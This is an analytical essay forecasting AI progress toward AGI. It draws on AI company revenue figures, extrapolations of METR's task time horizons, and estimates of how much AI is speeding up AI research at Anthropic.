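Some earlier totals for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic are too high because they use the $70 billion that news outlets reported for OpenAI in September. AI stocks fell the next month when a lower figure emerged (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). Axios reported that the $70 billion counted sales through partners in full, whereas OpenAI normally counts only its own share. With about $65 billion for Anthropic, the combined total should have been around $115 billion, not $135 billion. Anthropic does count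 such sales in full, so even the corrected total mixes two methods and is more useful for tracking growth than for measuring what customers spend.

Anthropic has since reported a revenue run rate of $81 billion (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*), which brings the two companies' total to about $131 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put that total at $30 billion at the start of the year and $105 billion in August. The total therefore more than quadrupled in eleven months, but since August it has grown at a rate of only about 2.4-fold a year.

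Three months is too short a period to establish a new trend, especially since OpenAI's growth is uneven. Its revenue grew 18% in the quarter that Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026) covered in August, and about 50% in the next, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). Early testers also disliked GPT-6.2, and customers who switch to a competitor reduce OpenAI's revenue but not the industry's.

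Anthropic's revenue growth is slowing too, though from a much higher rate. Its third-quarter revenue was 45% higher than in the previous quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). At that rate, revenue would grow 4.4-fold in a year, which would still be extraordinary for a company of its size. However, Anthropic warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply.

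You and Bye offer two explanations for the rapid growth earlier in 2026. Coding agents may have become good enough to cause a single burst of adoption, as ChatGPT did in 2023, after which OpenAI's growth fell from more than tenfold to threefold. Or each new level of ability may start its own wave of adoption, in which case revenue will keep growing quickly as long as AI keeps improving. The next year of revenue figures should help show which is right.

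Revenue can stay flat even while people use much more AI, because prices are falling. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year. A shortage of chips can also hold revenue back. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

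### War, recession and deliberate slowdown

A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories and halt the supply of leading AI chips. In February 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25% chance of an invasion before 2030. 80,000 Hours thinks new factories in the United States could restore some supply within a couple of years, and that a war might also lead governments to spend far more on AI. Companies could keep using the chips they already had, so an invasion in 2028 would affect a forecast for that year much less than one for 2032.

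A recession could have a quicker effect, because the companies depend on investors. OpenAI expected to spend $45 billion more than it took in during 2026 and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, though it reportedly still had $130 billion. Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in spending commitments, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter. The commitments equal more than 20 years of spending at that rate, and Anthropic will need far more revenue to meet them.

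A slump in AI investment could help cause a recession. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that AI-related investment accounted for almost 40% of US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025. But AI progress would not stop if investment only levelled off, because companies would still add chips every year, the chips would keep improving, and researchers could keep training new models.

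A deliberate slowdown could affect the 2028 date most directly, because governments can restrict the use of chips that companies already own. If governments paused large training runs but let factories keep making chips, companies could train much bigger models as soon as the pause ended and make up some of the lost time. Limits on chip production would have a more lasting effect. 80,000 Hours thinks a severe crackdown could cause a long delay, but doubts it would stop AI permanently, because the military and economic advantages are so large.

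## What does the growing length of AI tasks predict?

More computing power brings AGI closer only if it lets AI do more, so forecasters also need a measure of what AI can do. Many use METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. The AI Futures Project calls METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

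The length of tasks AI can complete has doubled many times since 2019. Extending this trend suggests that AI should be able to do a month's work with an 80% success rate sometime between February 2028 and February 2030, depending on which part of the past trend continues. It is harder to predict how much paid work such an AI could take over.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which has five steps:

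1. Collect tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228, which take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result.
2. Pay skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and average the times of those who succeed. Where there are no reliable times, estimate them.
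3. Have an AI agent attempt each task several times, and check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. Fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
5. Find the task lengths at which the curve passes through 80% and 50%.

METR (2026) gives the formula for the curve in an analysis of its modelling assumptions:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that best fit each model's results. The 80% horizon is then h × (1/4)^(1/β).

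METR's first measurement of GPT-5, in August 2025, put its time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for a 50% success rate and 25 minutes for an 80% success rate (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These figures imply a β of about 0.81. With that β, the curve predicts that GPT-5 would succeed on 66% of one-hour tasks and 27% of eight-hour tasks.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for a task, and agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and an AI's chance of success varies widely from one task to another. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

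### How fast the horizon has grown

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. It showed the horizon doubling about every seven months across models released since 2019.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the January 2026 revision of its task suite. The revision added 73 tasks, removed 15 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It did not change the long-run trend, but it made recent growth look faster.

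| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The often-quoted four-month doubling time for task length fits the trend since 2023 (131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161). From 2024 to the revision, the doubling time was closer to three months.

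Some of this change came from the choice of tasks. On the new suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The statistician William Fithian found another distortion when he reanalysed the data. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), he reports that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Models could therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one fairly easily, and a trend that starts with GPT-4 includes that easy stretch.

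But growth stayed fast after models passed it. The table gives METR's 50% horizons on the revised suite. The last row comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
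| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew twelvefold in just under a year, doubling about every three months. The intervals are wide, so the true rate could be much slower or faster.

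METR's further update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

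### Why the 228 tasks stopped being enough

To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and the January suite has few of them. None of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software engineering tasks at least some of the time. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

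With so little data on long tasks, results on easy tasks begin to affect the horizon estimate. When METR counted Opus 4.6 as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The formula assumes that a capable model almost never fails a very easy task, so a few such failures make the curve slope more gently, and it then drops to 50% at a longer task length. When METR left out the tasks it had published, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes.

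Small numbers of tasks distorted earlier results too. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but got a horizon of only 59 minutes because it failed all of the few tasks lasting two to four hours.

In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. The 80% horizon is still short enough that METR has more tasks near that length, so it is a better starting point for extrapolation.

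### Extending the line to a month and a year

The best models had an 80% horizon of about three hours in September 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, or 56 times as long, so the horizon must double 5.8 times to reach it. At four months per doubling, that would take 23 months. A working year of about 2,000 hours is 9.4 doublings away.

| Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 80% | Year-long tasks at 80% |
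|---|---|---|
| 89 days | February 2028 | December 2028 |
| 3.6 months | June 2028 | July 2029 |
| 4 months | August 2028 | October 2029 |
| 4 months until the end of 2027, then 7 | February 2029 | March 2031 |
| 7 months | February 2030 | March 2032 |

METR's latest measurements best fit the rows for 3.6 and four months. The mixed row applies if growth slows once companies can no longer increase the computing power they use for reinforcement learning faster than their total computing power. The November update shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

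These dates assume that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, and METR has found that the two trends are very similar. The date still depends heavily on the required success rate. If GPT-6 Astra can do a 40-hour task half the time and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, AI will be able to do month-long tasks half the time in about April 2027, more than a year before it can do them 80% of the time.

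An error in the starting figure matters less than an error in the growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, accounting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that would move the dates that assume a four-month doubling time by only about five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, and if it did, the doubling time could be wrong.

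The error could be larger for METR's 80% horizons. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that they are off by an order of magnitude. A tenfold error would move the dates that assume a four-month doubling time by 13 months.

### Small errors over many steps

Long tasks are hard partly because errors accumulate, so an agent that is 90% reliable at each step usually fails a 20-step task. This helps explain why horizons can grow exponentially. Suppose every step has the same chance of failing and the agent can't repair its mistakes. With a 10% failure rate, it has an even chance of completing about seven steps. At 1% that rises to 69 steps, and at 0.1% to 693. Each time the error rate halves, the length of task it can complete doubles. An agent's horizon could therefore double every four months just because its error rate halved every four months, even if it learned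 nothing specific to long projects.

Requiring higher reliability makes the horizon much shorter. If errors are equally likely at every step, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. A model with an 80% horizon of three hours would have a 99% horizon of only eight minutes. The real figure may be lower, because success falls off sooner in METR's data than this calculation implies. GPT-5's 80% horizon, for example, was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon.

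Nobody can currently measure a 99% horizon. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) estimates that doing so would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, almost all free of faults. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. Yet METR thinks some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, particularly where mistakes are costly and hard to spot.

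Where people can easily check the result, they can let the AI try again. Four attempts at 50% each would give a 94% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent, but often they are not. GPT-5 failed every time on a third of the tasks near its horizon, so more attempts could not have raised the share it solved much above two-thirds.

### Is growth getting faster?

Epoch AI found in April 2026 that progress had sped up on its own index of benchmarks, METR's 50% horizon and an index of mathematics tests, but not on a coding test called WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for each measure and checked how well each predicted the later data.

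Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on every measure except WeirdML. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. Epoch AI used the logarithm of METR's horizon, so a straight line on that measure means a constant doubling time. On WeirdML, a single line did best. That test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not been training models for those conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the trend.

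This is good evidence for extending the recent trend rather than the seven-month trend, at least for programming and mathematics. It is much weaker evidence that the doubling time will keep shrinking, because two straight lines describe only one change of pace. But Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four models to the horizons, and they match the past equally well, but their forecasts differ widely.

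METR thinks there is a good theoretical argument that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially. AGI should be able to do a task of any length that people can do, so its horizon would be infinite, and a horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* looks for signs of this faster growth in how steeply AI and human success rates fall as tasks get longer, but warns that the trend is noisy.

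Small changes in the doubling time have large effects on the forecast. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes either 10% less or 10% more time than the one before.

| Each doubling takes | Month at 80% | Year at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | March 2028 | October 2028 |
| The same time | August 2028 | October 2029 |
| 10% more time than the last | February 2029 | July 2031 |

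In the accelerating case, the doublings come so close together that the horizon becomes infinite in January 2030. METR says that this one assumption can move the first Automated Coder in the AI Futures Project's model from 2028 to 2050, and that little data exists to settle it.

Progress has already fallen behind the fastest version of the forecast. A reply to tdo pointed out that the accelerating line in *AI 2027* reached four-hour tasks at an 80% success rate by the end of 2025. The best models had reached only about three hours by September 2026. Task length could still grow faster later if AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that AI is already doing so at one company.

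### Software tasks and other work

METR's tasks cover only a small part of cognitive work. To see whether the trend holds elsewhere, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for mathematics contests and science questions were similar to those for software, at roughly one to three hours, and doubled every two to six months. On tasks that required AI to operate a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

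If the tasks AI can do in one skill are 100 times shorter but lengthening equally fast, that skill is 6.6 doublings behind. At four months per doubling, AI would reach month-long tasks in that skill in late 2030 instead of August 2028. This delay matters for AGI because an AI can't do most jobs until it has the skills that arrive last. The benchmarks also barely test the main skills of many common jobs. METR mentions management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

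In some fields the measure doesn't work, because a task's length is a poor guide to its difficulty for models. Models do nearly as well on questions about hour-long videos as on questions about short videos. The price of a freelance programming job also had no clear relationship with whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, which METR found surprising and could not explain.

METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. They have clear instructions and a definite right answer, and they don't involve other people. METR found in its original study that agents did worse on messier tasks. They also scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it.

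The November update therefore included tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR, whose staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. There are too few of these tasks to establish a trend.

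Data from AI companies suggests that the gap is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. Faisal reports that Naam put the horizon at 80% success at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Naam's ratio of 177 to 1 compares Google's figure with a horizon of 26.7 hours, which comes from converting scores on Epoch AI's index, not from METR's tests. If we compare the companies' figures with three hours instead, the gap is 11- to 20-fold.

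If horizons on real work grow as fast as METR's, a gap of that size delays the dates by 14 to 17 months. Naam argues that they grow more slowly, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much less between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If the slower growth continues, METR's trend is of little use for predicting when AI will do real jobs. But four months of data from one company can't establish that horizons on real work grow more slowly, and employees may give better models harder work, which would hide some of the improvement.

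The people METR timed were also new to each task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and a programmer who already knew the code would be quicker. If such a programmer needed a third of the time (an invented figure), today's three-hour horizon would equal one hour of that programmer's work, and the four-month dates would come about six months later. But METR also ignores failed human attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that counting them would raise the horizons by 28–47%. Neither correction changes the growth rate if it applies equally to old and new models.

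### How long a horizon does a job need?

Nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need to do a whole job. Most month-long projects involve colleagues and feedback, and METR's tasks involved neither as of its January note. In METR's example, an AI with a three-year horizon might need as much guidance from a manager as a person would over three years, or none at all, and the measurements can't show which.

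The length of a job is also a poor guide to the time horizon an AI needs to do it. Someone may stay in a support job for ten years while handling requests that take ten minutes each. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, so in principle an AI with a short horizon could do that job, provided it was reliable enough and knew what the employer wanted. Leading a research project for a year is different, because each decision depends on what happened before. For now, AI struggles even with shorter work. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

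Longer horizons may also save less labour than they seem to. An AI that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes a person longer to fix. METR therefore warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation.

Forecasters who use the trend have to choose a threshold. If the doubling time stayed at four months, AI would reach Kokotajlo's threshold for an Automated Coder, an 80% horizon of about a year, in October 2029. That is almost two years later than his median forecast from August, so his forecast relies heavily on growth speeding up.

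## How much is AI speeding up AI research?

Kokotajlo expects growth to speed up because AI has begun to help improve AI. A better model makes researchers faster, so they finish the next model sooner, and that model makes them faster still. If this feedback is strong, forecasts that extend a past trend give dates that are too late, because they assume that research will continue at the pace that produced the trend. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research could compress many years of progress into months.

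Suppose a milestone is 24 months away at the old pace. If AI doubles the pace and the pace then stays constant, the milestone arrives in 12 months. If the pace doubles again after six months, it arrives in nine.

Forecasters can easily count this effect twice. A trend fitted to data from 2025 and 2026 already includes the effect of whatever help AI gave researchers in those years, so only further acceleration should bring the forecast date forward. The forecasts therefore depend on how much AI helps now and how quickly that help is growing.

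### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence is METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the team neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

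METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one score by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. METR compared the rise in scores since October 2025 with the rise between March 2024 and October 2025.

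| Estimate | Speed-up | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2× | 1.3× to 3× would not surprise METR |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9× | 1.5× to 2.8× (95% interval) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing it | – | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× | – |

Anthropic made about two years of progress in one. Most of the team agreed with this overall judgement, which covers only "well-specified tasks", those that a program or a language model can grade.

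The 95% interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR assumes task difficulty is distributed, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The published scores alone therefore can't rule out a small acceleration.

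METR gives two possible explanations for why its estimate was lower, at 1.4, when it included all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the improvement since. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Only the first explanation would mean that the true speed-up is smaller than 1.9.

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, but confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

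So far, AI mostly helps people do research. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's view that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it could soon. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

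### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

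The redactions prevent readers from checking the finding about bottlenecks or the 80% figure, since the reasons for that figure are missing. Readers can still debate the 1.9 figure because METR published the scores behind it.

METR notes that criticising redactions could cost it future access to companies, which gave it some incentive to be lenient. But it was not trying to confirm what it already believed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

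Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two, though Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

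### Could the jump have another cause?

In the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's recent speedup may be a one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement learning rather than the result of coding agents. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents for that jump, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025, so it may have had the same gain a year later.

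This would help explain why the speed-up shrinks to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, whose acceleration came earlier. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. But METR's 80% refers to the present pace, and METR had evidence about that pace that nostalgebraist could not see.

Another possibility is that Anthropic's large Mythos models caused a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump with Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate matches the scores quite well, but that a jump alone does not. Mowshowitz agrees that public models alone could suggest a jump with no lasting change, but thinks the scores of newer internal models rule that out.

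More data should help distinguish these explanations. After a one-off gain, scores would rise along a steeper but straight line. If AI is causing the acceleration and its help keeps growing, the line should keep getting steeper.

### From a doubled pace to tenfold faster researchers

Researchers have to work much more than twice as fast to double the pace of progress, because much of that progress comes from computing power. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) uses a three-step calculation to estimate how much faster they would need to work. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

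1. **Better algorithms must supply all the extra progress.** Training compute has not sped up, so Cotra estimates that the efficiency of algorithms must be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain, she uses 2 to 3.
2. **Researchers also need compute for experiments.** Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally. In symbols, R = √(L × C), where R is the rate of research progress, L is labour and C is experiment compute. If compute stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of the gain in R, or 4 to 9 times.
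3. **Ideas get harder to find.** Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the necessary speed-up may have reached about 10.

The growth rates that 80,000 Hours uses (fourfold a year from training compute and threefold from algorithms) lead to a similar answer. Two years of progress in one year requires effective compute to grow 144-fold. Training compute still grows fourfold, so algorithms must improve 36-fold, which would previously have taken 3.3 years. The table repeats the calculation for smaller speed-ups and leaves out Cotra's third step.

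| Overall speed-up | How much faster algorithms must improve | How much faster researchers must work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 1.9× | 3.6× |
| 1.7× | 2.6× | 6.7× |
| 2× | 3.3× | 10.6× |

So the tenfold figure depends heavily on METR's estimate. It also depends on Cotra's choice to weight labour and compute equally for simplicity. If labour counts for 60% of research progress, the speed-up required in the last row is about 7 times, and if it counts for 40%, about 19 times.

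Cotra's tenfold speed-up is a demanding standard. It is equivalent to every researcher experiencing ten days for each day that passes outside, including the time they spend reading, thinking and in meetings. Giving each researcher nine assistants would achieve much less. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the same standard and says AI was very unlikely to be providing even a fourfold speed-up.

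### The simple uplift model

The AI Futures Project forecasts the Automated Coder from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the group subtracts 1 to get the part that AI adds, and assumes that this part doubles at regular intervals:

U(t) = 1 + (U₀ − 1) × 2^(t/D)

Here U₀ is today's uplift, t is the number of months from now, and D is the doubling time in months. In August 2026 Kokotajlo put today's uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The part that AI adds, which is the uplift minus 1, must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

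| Date | Part that AI adds | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 1 | 2× |
| January 2027 | 2 | 3× |
| June 2027 | 4 | 5× |
| November 2027 | 8 | 9× |
| April 2028 | 16 | 17× |
| May 2028 | 19 | 20× |

All three inputs are uncertain, but some matter more than others.

| Input changed | Months needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4× | 13 | September 2027 |
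| Uplift is only 1.04× | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling takes 10 months | 42 | March 2030 |
| An Automated Coder needs 32× | 25 | September 2028 |

The doubling time is the weakest of these inputs. It comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of their coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The part that AI adds therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the latest model in the survey, Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it further, to five months.

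Exaggeration by staff would not necessarily bias the estimate. If they always reported three times what AI actually adds, the doubling time would stay the same. But if they exaggerated more as enthusiasm for coding agents grew, the true doubling time would be longer than the estimate.

The full AI Futures Model also includes the feedback. It calculates how fast algorithms improve from the work of human engineers and AI agents, experiment compute, and research taste. Better algorithms and more training compute raise effective compute, which makes the agents more capable, and the cycle repeats. The modeled uplift doubles faster as AI takes over more of the work. That helps explain why Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, six months earlier than the simple calculation gives.

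### Why the forecast moved to 2027

In August Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029. By 10 November every member thought it would probably arrive in 2027, mainly because of METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues estimate from that assessment that AI is making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. (AI's 80% share of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) That speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

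The group then estimated the date of a SAR in several ways.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's estimates of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
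| A simple feedback model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model with a 1.7× speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first method matters most for someone who accepts nostalgebraist's explanation. It assumes that the faster pace will last, whatever caused it, but won't increase further. A one-off gain from reinforcement learning could therefore still lead to a SAR in 2027. However, the method requires converting points on a benchmark index into research taste, which is hard to measure. The August post cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers.

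The last method gives the earliest date and deserves the least weight. The researchers ran the model many times with different settings and kept the runs that matched the new evidence. Such a large speed-up was very rare even with Kokotajlo's settings, so the February date comes from extreme runs of a model that had just failed. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

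Most of the other methods also give 2027, but they are not independent. They use METR's assessment, Anthropic's internal data or the opinions of Anthropic's staff, so an error in how one company measures its progress would affect several of them at once. METR's *Notes* describe an earlier model, a simplified version of the AI Futures Model published in February 2026, that predicted 99% automation of AI research much later, in about 2032.

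### People misjudge how much AI helps them

METR has tested AI's effect on programmers with randomised trials. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and had them do 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, choosing at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. METR found that AI made them 19% slower, but afterwards they still thought it had cut their time by 20%.

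A later trial, with results published in February 2026, found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought these figures were too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. This problem makes such trials harder to run as AI improves.

Surveys don't have that problem, but they depend on people's impressions. In METR (2026), a survey about AI use, the median respondent said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. The gain in speed is usually larger than the gain in value, because people use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth much of their time before.

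| What someone measured | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Open-source developers' speed, trial in early 2025 | 0.84× |
| Developers' speed, trial published in February 2026 | 1.04–1.2× |
| Value of respondents' work, METR survey | 1.4–2× |
| Respondents' speed, METR survey | 3× |
| Anthropic staff's coding, own estimate, April 2026 | 4× |
| Code that Anthropic's staff add per day, spring 2026 | 8× |
| Anthropic staff's work, informal polls, October 2026 | 12× |
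| Improvement of Anthropic's models, October 2026 | About 2× |

These figures can all be right, because they measure different things. The figure of 12 comes from polls on the messaging service Slack in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra notes that the results are close to her tenfold estimate, but they are mild support at best, given how badly the developers in the 2025 trial misjudged their own productivity.

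In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) says the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the way the questions were framed.

Respondents to METR's own survey also expected slower growth than the uplift model assumes. They estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. By these estimates, the value AI adds doubled about every seven months in the past year, but respondents expected the next doubling to take about 20 months. Using seven months in the simple model moves the Automated Coder to early 2029. This comparison is rough because respondents estimated the value of all their work, while the model uses coding speed.

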